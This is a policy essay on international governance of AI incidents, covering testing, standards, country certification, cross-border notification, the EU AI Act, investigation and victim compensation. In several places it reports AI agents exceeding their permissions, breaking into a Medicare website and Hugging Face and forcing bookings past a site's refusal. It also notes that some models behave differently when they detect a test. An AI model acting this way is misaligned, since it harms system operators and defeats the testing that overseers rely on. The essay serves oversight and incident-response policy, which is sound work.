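Scientists can still learn a good deal from released models. If open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, anyone with enough computing power can study roughly what the closed models could do within the past year. Before the public knew about the 2026 break-ins, the panel also warned that agents were violating instructions, so it identified the right kind of risk without seeing the models concerned. But its warning was too general to have prompted Services Australia to check its website in June.

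### Should governments approve the findings?

Governments can pressure or ignore scientists whose conclusions they dislike. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by having governments help choose its questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later.

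The IPCC's process is slow. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years and that politics has made approval increasingly difficult. A panel on AI could hardly work that way, because even at the slowest doubling rate the UN's scientists cite, the tasks agents can complete would become about a thousand times longer in six years.

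Governments therefore gave the AI panel more independence. Developing countries wanted some government guidance and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence. Both groups wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. When governments created the panel, they also left its detailed working rules undecided.

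The panel's members promise not to take instructions, and no single country or company employs enough of them to control the report. Both facts help keep the panel independent, but a published policy on conflicts of interest would protect it better, particularly when the panel assesses a member's own employer. Even an independent panel cannot make governments listen, and this one may be easier to ignore than the IPCC.

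### Do the projects duplicate each other?

Bengio leads or helps lead both assessments and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UN panel also cites that report when it describes the evidence dilemma. Because of this overlap, governments should not treat agreement between the two assessments as independent confirmation.

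The international report says it narrowed its subject partly to complement the UN panel. The two also publish at different times of the year, which is useful in a field that changes this fast. Each project includes countries that another lacks. China takes part in every project except the network of institutes, while the United States belongs to the network but did not join its test of agents. A single body might be more efficient, but losing either country would weaken it more.

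### Do test results apply in other countries?

The joint tests suggest that a model's safety results in English often do not hold in other languages. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages, so a government cannot estimate a Telugu score by subtracting a fixed amount from the English one. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so it is risky to save money by testing in those languages without human reviewers.

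Another difficulty, besides language, is that an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and setting. The UN's scientists therefore want evaluators to test the whole deployed system, which may differ from one country to the next.

Countries can share test tasks even where one country's scores do not apply in another. The network could write a task based on the warehouse case and its faulty booking site. Singapore might run it 100 times and see 3 forced bookings. An institute in D could translate the task, replace the site with a copy of one that local businesses use, and see 12 forced bookings in 100 runs.

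## How can countries prevent harm and contain it?

If an institute in D sees 12 forced bookings in 100 runs, it has found a risk but cannot fix the agent. The company in A would have to retrain the model or add a check, and D's government may have no way to make it do so. Governments can agree in advance on rules that A will enforce at home. They can also agree on how to warn each other and how to stop an agent already causing harm abroad.

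### Standards, thresholds and prohibitions

A technical standard turns a general aim, such as "agents should respect access controls", into something an inspector can check. For example, a standard might require an agent to stop and ask its user when a booking site refuses a request, and allow no more than one failure in 1,000 test runs.

Someone then has to check that products meet the standard. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited bodies certify AI systems, so that regulators in countries with different laws can rely on the same certificate. Companies would have a commercial reason to take part, because they would repeat fewer checks and could enter foreign markets more easily. But if the certificate were based on English-language tests, D's regulator would learn little from it about an agent working in D's language. The certificate could also go out of date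 as soon as a customer connected the agent to a new tool.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine leading companies' safety and security practices, using standards that several governments endorse. An auditor at OpenAI in early July 2026 could have asked why the hacking test was continuing after the June alarm. The paper warns that auditors, who usually have far less money than developers, could face liability out of proportion to their fees. It also finds that companies' terms of service can deter honest researchers, who fear losing their accounts or being sued. It recommends legal protection for researchers who follow good practice.

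Governments that want stricter rules for the most powerful models need a threshold at which those rules begin. The computing used in training is the easiest thing to measure. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests requiring licences above a figure such as 10²⁴ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time would need about 79 years to reach that threshold, while 1,000 such chips would need 29 days. The paper also proposes licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would make a training run of this size hard to hide.

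A computing threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed halved every year, a model that just reached the threshold in 2023 could be matched in 2026 by one that used an eighth as much and didn't require a licence. Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. The World Internet Conference team wants such thresholds in place before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. But governments would need a test they all trust, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A prohibition can be simpler because governments may not need to agree first on how to measure capabilities. For example,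 they could ban AI products that undress people in photographs.

Any of these rules could fail if one country ignored it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers markets where many agents trade with each other, argues for harmonising rules across countries so that misaligned agents have no safe havens. It adds that countries may need ways to verify each other's compliance.

### Certifying countries

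Trager and colleagues propose a way to do this, in which an international body judges governments and leaves it to them to judge companies:

1. Countries with advanced AI regulators help others set up similar agencies.
2. Governments agree on minimum standards and create an International AI Organization to develop them further.
3. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
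4. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, or that companies made with such AI.
5. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other important inputs to uncertified countries.
6. In the strictest version, a country must adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate.

The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions: each country would like the others to bear the cost. Suppose country Z fails its assessment. D gains $50 million a year from Z's AI products and suffers $5 million of harm from them, so it would rather keep buying. But if D would lose its own certificate for doing so, along with $400 million a year of trade with certified countries, it will stop buying from Z.

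This works much less well if the United States is the country that fails, because most countries would lose more by giving up American AI than by changing the rule. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key market could weaken or destroy the agreement.

To help protect companies' secrets, the plan would also have the home country's regulator inspect its own companies, and the international body inspect the regulator. That should make the plan easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, though a government might go easy on a company it wanted to protect. Countries without enough experts could ask the international body to inspect companies for them. The plan could reserve seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. This might persuade those countries to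 join, but they would then help run the body that assessed them.

Little has come of the proposal so far. It called for governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. The Bletchley summit took place two months after the paper was revised, and three years later no international body certifies countries' AI regulation. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but mainly because of security and rivalry, so a country can't escape the restrictions just by regulating AI better. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference team lists promoting safe AI among the new organization's purposes, which is a much weaker task than certifying governments.

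### What do aviation audits achieve?

Trager and colleagues borrow much of their plan from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, began auditing countries' safety oversight in 1999 and publishes their scores. By January 2025, it had carried out audit work in 187 countries, which oversee 99% of international air traffic. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that a "significant safety concern" means a state is not supervising aviation well enough, but not necessarily that a particular airline is unsafe.

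ICAO leaves penalties to individual countries. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes how the agency assesses whether foreign governments meet ICAO's standards. When Costa Rica failed in 2019, the FAA barred its airlines from starting new services to the United States. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that they could continue their existing flights. A partial penalty like this is easier to impose than a complete ban. An AI version might block only a country's new models and leave its current products on sale.

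The results are mixed. After 25 years of audits, the average score was 67.71% at the end of 2024, and the weakest area was accident investigation, at about 56% (ICAO, 2025). Over three years, auditors identified eleven new significant safety concerns, and by the end nine concerns were unresolved in six countries, including Russia. Ten audit activities did not go ahead as planned because governments asked to postpone them.

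The audits also help countries improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there, and the country resolved a serious safety concern. Many countries would need similar help with AI.

The comparison with aviation is weakest at the border, because officials can turn away an airliner that needs to land, but an online service needs no such permission. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. The agent that entered the Medicare website was not an import, so trade restrictions could have prevented the breach only indirectly, by giving the US government a reason to supervise OpenAI's tests.

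### When must one government warn another?

Some harm will occur even with good rules, and other countries can limit it only if they know about it. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had told the world. Governments agreed on a notification treaty within five months. It took effect a month later and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

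The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident meets two conditions. First, it must happen at a listed kind of facility or activity, such as a reactor or a waste store, and must have released radioactive material or be likely to. Second, the release must have crossed a border, or be one that could cross a border, in a way that could matter for another state's safety. The convention covers private companies' reactors as well as the state's own.

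The state must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and promptly supply details such as the likely cause and the weather forecast. Every party must have a contact point available at all times.

The World Health Organization (WHO)'s International Health Regulations are broader. They bind 196 countries and cover public health risks of any origin, according to the WHO, so a list of facilities would not be enough. The WHO's *Reporting events* says countries should assess an event within 48 hours by asking four questions. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

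Similar questions might work for AI. The Medicare breach would probably have passed the test even though it did little damage.

| Question, adapted for AI | Answer for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Is the harm serious? | Probably not |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? | Yes, because agents using the same model could enter systems elsewhere |
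| Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict the product? | Unclear |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If it had told the US government that day, and officials had taken the full 48 hours to assess it and 24 hours to send the warning, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. The rule could not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the breach. It would also have needed a second rule requiring the company to tell its government.

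A list like the nuclear treaty's would suit activities that governments already know to be dangerous, such as tests of hacking agents with reduced safeguards. The four questions would suit unexpected events, but answering them requires judgement. According to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, Britain's contact point makes an initial assessment of unlisted events with disease experts. An equivalent contact point for AI would need people who could tell an ordinary software fault from an agent that might break into other systems.

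A government may also keep quiet because it fears how other countries will react. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from the region within days. The health regulations are meant to discourage overreaction. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026) explains that a country's measures must not restrict traffic more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well. A country that significantly interferes with traffic must inform the WHO within 48 hours. A similar rule for AI would let a government report a faulty agent with less fear that other countries would ban all its AI products.

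### The Grok images

In December 2025, users discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, would undress people in photographs they uploaded. It was soon producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualised images an hour, including images of children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) describes how governments responded separately. Many dealt with X, the social network on which Grok operates.

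| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Demanded that X report on its compliance with the law |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Britain | Opened an investigation by Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| 14 January | xAI | Announced limits, including blocks where such images are illegal |
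| 16 January | California | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter |
| 3 February | France | Searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider inquiry |

Brazilian prosecutors also threatened legal action, and American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia had the most immediate effect, but only on people using Grok there. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after the company gave assurances. The orders and investigations did not themselves stop the images, although they probably helped persuade xAI to announce its limits. Because so many authorities acted at once, it is hard to say whose pressure mattered most.

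Blocking the images country by country stopped only users in countries with a ban. Someone elsewhere could still upload a photograph of a woman in Indonesia, and the resulting image could reach her family and colleagues online. To protect her, xAI had to stop Grok from making such images for anyone.

Just Security's conclusion that nobody could have stopped Grok effectively without coordination between countries seems too strong. xAI has its headquarters in California, whose attorney general did not send the letter until two days after the company had announced its limits on Grok. Faster action by California alone might have achieved more than action by a dozen foreign authorities. Coordination would have mattered most if California had done nothing, or if smaller countries had needed a country with a large market to back their demands.

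The article proposes a rapid response network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, that would exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crossed a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements that require each of them to meet a shared minimum duty and to respond as far as its own law allows. According to the article, both measures could start within months because they need no new treaty body. The Budapest Convention's round-the-clock network already does something similar, but only for criminal investigations.

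The proposed trigger is too wide because almost any harm from a widely used AI product crosses a border. The network would need a filter such as the WHO's four questions, or serious warnings could get lost among complaints about false chatbot answers. Many of the institutes can test a model but cannot order a company to change it, so they would also need a link to officials with legal powers.

Grok was in some ways an easy case for regulators because the images were public, everyone knew which company was responsible, and any of them could reproduce the fault by typing a request. But governments may learn that an AI agent has broken into a computer system only when the developer tells them.

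### Suspending a service

Once governments know about a dangerous agent, the developer can usually stop it if it runs on the developer's own servers. But a shutdown can also cut off users who have no connection to the government's concern, as happened when Anthropic's customers lost access to two models because of the American export order of June 2026.

Suppose suspending an agent would cost its users $2 million a day, and there is a 30% chance that the agent is doing $5 million of harm a day. The expected harm is $1.5 million a day, so suspension costs more than it saves. If reports of similar incidents from a second country raise the chance to 60%, the expected harm is $3 million a day and suspension is worthwhile. Sharing information can therefore justify a suspension that no country could justify on its own evidence.

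A narrower measure may be better still. If turning off the agent's web access costs $400,000 a day and prevents nearly all the harm, governments should ask for that first. The World Internet Conference team lists alternatives to a shutdown, including having a person take over, reducing what the system can do, and restoring an earlier version.

Countries could agree in advance who may request a suspension, what evidence they must provide and when the suspension ends. The developer's home government would normally have to enforce it. Other governments could block the service in their own territory, but an agent could still reach their computers through a server elsewhere.

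### Are countries prepared?

The World Internet Conference team looked for such arrangements in 24 countries: 13 high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer ones. It answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, and used the answers to grade 22 broader capacities from S (the best) to D. The team describes grades S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

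| Capacity | Share of countries with grade S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | Around 40% |
| Agent permissions, responsibility and traceability | About a third |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Recognition of foreign certificates, disputes and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% |
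| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

Countries are better prepared to write rules than to carry them out together. Fewer than 30% of 24 countries, or at most seven, have relatively stable arrangements for warning each other and practising together. Governments that rely on certificates should also worry, because few countries are well equipped to recognise certificates or settle disputes about them.

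The grades depend heavily on the team's own criteria. To get an A for cross-border notification, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024 and have either an information-sharing agreement that covers AI or a joint warning or guidance document with a foreign institution. A country with excellent private channels but no exercise would not get an A. For agents, an A requires official rules and a regulator that has warned about a particular agent product, investigated it or ordered corrections, so a country with good rules that nobody has yet needed to use would not get an A either.

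The researchers used public sources and did the grading themselves. They accept that failing to find an arrangement does not prove a country lacks one. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU laws, so their results are not fully independent. The review ended on 31 August 2026, before Australia learned of the Medicare breach and planned its reforms. But more than half of the countries reviewed are high-income, and these did better overall, so the world as a whole may be less prepared than the figures suggest.

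A good grade would also not prove that an arrangement works in an emergency. Services Australia had an address for security tips when OpenAI's email arrived, but the warning still took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Exercises can reveal such problems beforehand. In April 2026, the WHO ran an exercise called Polaris II, in which several countries tested how they would share information and move staff during a disease outbreak.

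An AI exercise could start with an official in country A reporting at 2.42 am that an agent has entered a health website in country D. The organisers would measure how long it takes to reach someone who can check the website. They could then have D ask country C to preserve the server records and A to pause the agent. The World Internet Conference team recommends agreeing beforehand on specialist contact points, deadlines and the conditions for involving more senior officials. Running the exercise without notice would show whether people follow these arrangements.

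### What works on a downloaded model?

All of this is harder if the agent runs on an open-weight model that someone has downloaded.

| Measure | Could it limit an agent on a downloaded model? |
|---|---|
| Standards and thresholds | Yes, before the developer releases the model, but hardly at all afterwards |
| Prohibitions | Only if police can find the person running it |
| Certification of countries | Partly, through rules on releases and hosting companies |
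| Suspension | Only one copy at a time, if a hosting company cooperates |
| Warnings | Yes, if they tell possible victims what to repair |
| Joint exercises | Yes, if people practise for an agent that no developer can switch off |

Limits on computing help much less after a model is released, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can run on a single advanced chip, so a rule for data centres with 1,000 chips would miss someone using it at home. Trager and colleagues recognise that containing a trained model is harder than supervising its development. They want rules that apply before and during training, along with security measures against unauthorised copying.

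The World Internet Conference team suggests releasing open models in stages, according to their capabilities and the risk of misuse. A developer could first offer a model only on its own servers, monitor misuse for six months and then decide whether to publish the weights. This would delay the benefits for researchers and countries that want a model nobody can take away. The team also wants records of who adapts and redistributes open models. Such records might help with reputable companies, but a person planning to misuse a model can avoid registering.

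Warnings are still useful when nobody can find the agent, because they can help protect its targets. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its systems before it knew whose agents had used them, and it would have needed to do the same if a stranger had been running a downloaded model. If the first business hit by a forced booking reported how the agent did it, D's contact point could alert every firm that runs similar software. The booking software's operator could then fix the faulty check before another agent tried it, even if the police never found out who ran the first one.

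## What should follow an incident?

A warning can protect other businesses from an agent's attack, but the first victim has already lost its orders. The warehouse owner in D still wants to know what happened and who will pay, and the company in A still has an agent that forces bookings. Someone should report the incident, an investigator should find its cause, the developer should correct the fault, and the victim should receive compensation. Governments have made the most progress on reporting.

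### Who must report, and how fast?

Companies have often decided for themselves what to do after an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. No American federal law clearly requires companies to report such cases. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

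The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a form for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

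The act does not say how many days "undue delay" means. A voluntary code that OpenAI and several other developers have signed, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets deadlines that start when the company learns its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
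- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

Companies have less time to report a cyberattack than a death, perhaps because the attack may still be spreading. The first report must describe the victims and the chain of events as far as the company knows them. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

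It is less clear which incidents count. The act's definition covers the harms on this list except cybersecurity breaches, which appear only in the code and in non-binding Commission guidelines. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

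OpenAI reported that incident, though Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found the report insufficient. OpenAI filed no formal report about its agents' use in May of RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The company also did not report its agents' use of the German wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* infers that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty narrowly.

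### The EU's postponed duty

The other duty, in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider has 15 days to report an incident to the authorities of the EU country where it occurred. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first, as OpenAI later wished it had done in Australia.

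Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers almost no systems yet because the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the act in July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

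The amendment also changes who hears about an incident. If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, its reports will usually go to the AI Office. The office must then pass the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. Suppose an American developer with a representative in Ireland sells software that harms patients in Portugal. The office would have to tell the Irish authority, but the new paragraph does not mention notifying the Portuguese one.

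The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 has a similar weakness. If the location of an incident is unknown, the report goes to the country where the deployer has its business, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). That could easily be the wrong country when the incident involves an agent.

### What do California and the OECD ask for?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

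The definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries that follow when a developer loses control of a model or someone steals or tampers with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that endangers more than 50 people or threatens more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. From the beginning of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the agent break-ins so far has clearly met it.

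The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework lists 29 things to record about an incident, such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system's task. A complete report must include seven of them, but the framework does not require anyone to file one. The framework is meant to make reports from different countries comparable, and the European Commission (2025) says it wants EU incident monitoring to follow it where possible.

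### Would anyone have had to tell Services Australia?

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

| Rule | Does it cover the breach? | Who must receive a report? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Doubtful: an unreleased model caused slight harm outside the EU | The AI Office, and national authorities in the EU where appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No: the agent was not a high-risk system on the EU market | Authorities in the EU |
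| California's SB 53 | Apparently not: nobody was hurt | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| OECD framework | Yes, as a format for describing it | Nobody |

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. If it had treated the incident as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, the AI Office would have heard by 17 August, 24 days before Services Australia did. The AI Office would then have known about a security flaw in an Australian government website but had no duty to tell Australia.

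Older data breach laws require notice to victims, but they usually put the duty on the organisation whose systems were breached, which assumes that the organisation knows about the breach. When an agent breaks in on its own, the company running it may be the only one that knows, so the duty should also fall on that company. A law could require any developer or deployer that learns of such an intrusion to tell the operator of the affected system within five days, whatever country the operator is in. California could pass such a law for companies based there without waiting for a treaty.

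A wider duty to report would bring more false alarms. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries, who recognised that broad definitions of an incident create noise while narrow ones leave out near misses. One suggestion was to make reports of severe incidents compulsory and reports of near misses voluntary. The document also warns that reporting rules without enforcement speed up the recording of incidents but do not prevent them.

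### What if several agents cause the harm?

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the Commission's draft guidance assumes an incident comes from one faulty system and one event. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without an explicit agreement. In the cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split the work into tasks that looked innocent individually. Fernández Ashman and colleagues doubt that the draft would clearly make such an attack reportable.

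In the chain of three booking agents described earlier, each company could check its own records, find that its agent had done something fairly ordinary, and decide in good faith that it had nothing to report. The act is broader than the draft, since it covers a system that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The Commission could therefore tell companies to report when their system was probably one of several causes.

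Better guidance on Article 73 would not cover every example in the article. The article also cites the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and share prices briefly collapsed. Neither trading software nor fuel-pricing software is on the act's list of high-risk uses, so only legislators could bring them under Article 73.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. The code of practice partly provides this for general-purpose models by asking companies to tell outsiders where they can report. Outsiders, such as the volunteers who found the posts on the German wiki, could be especially useful in multi-agent cases because they may see the whole chain.

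### Who should investigate?

Under Article 73, the provider investigates its own incident. It must cooperate with the authorities and inform them before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This protects some of the evidence, but the provider still decides what to examine. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, though it could have refused.

When an aircraft crashes, the country where it crashed normally leads the investigation, not the manufacturer. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, that country can delegate the investigation to another. Other countries' representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all relevant evidence and comment on the draft report. A country whose citizens died may send an expert, who has fewer rights than these representatives. The final report should appear within a year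 if possible.

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX closely parallel cross-border AI harm because software designed in the United States contributed to deaths abroad. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false sensor readings. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people in total. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations, and American investigators took part with Boeing advising them. American and French investigators later disagreed publicly with parts of Ethiopia's report but could not stop Ethiopia from publishing it.

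The same rule would put D in charge of the warehouse case and let A, B and C take part. An aircraft's wreckage is usually where it crashed, but D's investigators would need the model from A, the employee's instructions from B and the server records from C. A treaty would have to oblige A to preserve the exact version of the model and let D's investigators test it. The EU's AI Office already has similar powers over some AI systems, though only to check compliance with the AI Act. It can order a company to keep relevant data and give access to its system, but it can inspect premises only within the EU.

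Choosing a country to lead the investigation is also harder when one model causes trouble in many countries. If the 100 or so organisations that OpenAI notified were in 30 countries, 30 separate investigations of the same models would waste a lot of time. The developer's country could lead instead, but it might protect the company. The affected countries could also agree on a leader, as Ukraine and the Netherlands did after flight MH17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Ukraine delegated the main investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 of the 298 people on board.

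### Why keep findings apart from blame?

Annex 13 says that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and that it should not "apportion blame or liability". A pilot or engineer who fears prison will tell investigators less, so countries must keep witness statements and cockpit recordings out of court unless an authority decides that disclosure matters more than the damage it may do to future investigations.

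After MH17 was shot down, the Dutch Safety Board reported that a Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft, but did not say who had fired the missile. A separate criminal investigation dealt with that question, and a Dutch court convicted three men in 2022.

Separating investigation from punishment would help with AI too. The OpenAI staff who advised in June that the hacking test could continue would probably speak more freely to someone who could not pass their words to California's attorney general. The AI Office cannot offer them that protection, because it both investigates and imposes fines.

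But victims also need evidence. A reasonable compromise would keep interviews confidential and give victims the action logs, which do not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. In the EU, the AI Office may use what it collects under its new inspection powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. It must publish its decisions, which might help a claimant, but it apparently could not simply hand the logs to the warehouse owner.

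### Could an independent body do it?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled on the agency that investigates American transport accidents. In 2022, the United States set up a similar body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and industry experts. In 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email.

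The US Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A similar body for AI incidents would need legal powers to obtain records, members without ties to developers, and protection from sudden dismissal.

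An international body would also have to persuade governments to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable technology. Investigators may not need the model's weights, though, because they could watch the developer rerun the agent's task and take away only the results. A government might still refuse if the model had military uses.

Confidentiality between companies is another obstacle. According to The Future Society's document, contracts often stop developers and deployers from seeing each other's data, so neither can tell whether a fault lay in the model, in later training or in the surrounding software. Investigators may not know which system was involved or where else it is running. A body with a right to both companies' records could locate the fault, but identifying the system and where else it is running would also require a register of important systems.

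### Will anyone correct the fault?

In aviation, a government that receives a safety recommendation does not have to follow it, but must say within 90 days what it will do or why it will do nothing. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, three months before the second crash, an FAA analysis estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem.

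The EU gives its authorities more power than this. Under Article 73, they must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. Where one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can order corrections and charge a company that refuses up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with yearly sales of $36.5 billion would pay at most $5 million a day, which is probably enough to make it take the order seriously.

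Other developers' agents may have the same fault. Participants in The Future Society's discussion wanted international organisations to build shared collections of incidents, so that countries could learn from each other's. To help developers, these collections would need to record causes as well as losses like the one in D. For example, if investigators found that an agent forced bookings because its training rewarded finished tasks too strongly, developers in other countries could check their own training.

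### How do other industries pay victims?

A correction does not compensate the warehouse owner for lost orders, and an ordinary lawsuit might not either. For some dangerous activities, governments have set up schemes that pay victims without requiring proof of fault. Tran compares the schemes for nuclear power and vaccines, and the treaties on oil spills and space objects are also relevant.

| Scheme | Who pays first? | Is fault needed? | Cap | Who pays above it? |
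|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents: Paris and Brussels conventions | The reactor's operator, through insurance | No | At least €700 million | The reactor's home state (€500 million), then all member states together (€300 million) |
| Oil spills: 1992 conventions | The tanker's owner, through insurance | No | Depends on the ship's size, up to about $125 million | A fund financed by companies that receive oil, up to a total of about $285 million |
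| Space objects: 1972 Liability Convention | The launching state | Not for damage on the ground | None | Not applicable |
| COVID-19 vaccines in 92 poorer economies: COVAX scheme | A fund financed by a levy on doses | No | A fixed lump sum | Nobody |

Some countries have joined a supplementary oil fund that raises the total to about $1 billion.

Under the nuclear treaties, every claim goes to the reactor's operator, even if a supplier made the faulty part. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims know whom to sue, and insurers don't have to cover every supplier for the same accident. Tran notes that Germany and Austria disputed the idea when governments drafted the Paris Convention, because it lets a careless supplier escape liability. Claims for damaged property generally expire after ten years. Later amendments allow 30 years for injuries, since radiation can cause illness long afterwards.

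The oil treaties would suit the warehouse owner better in one respect, because they can compensate fishermen and hotels for lost income even when the oil has not touched anything they own. An AI treaty could likewise cover income lost to overwritten orders, avoiding the economic loss rule that makes ordinary lawsuits difficult.

Under the space treaty, a state must pay for damage caused by a private company's rocket as well as by its own. Victims cannot claim directly, so their government must claim for them. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981. A similar rule for AI would have let Australia claim the cost of the Medicare breach investigation from the United States without proving that American officials had done anything wrong. The United States seems very unlikely to agree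 to such a rule.

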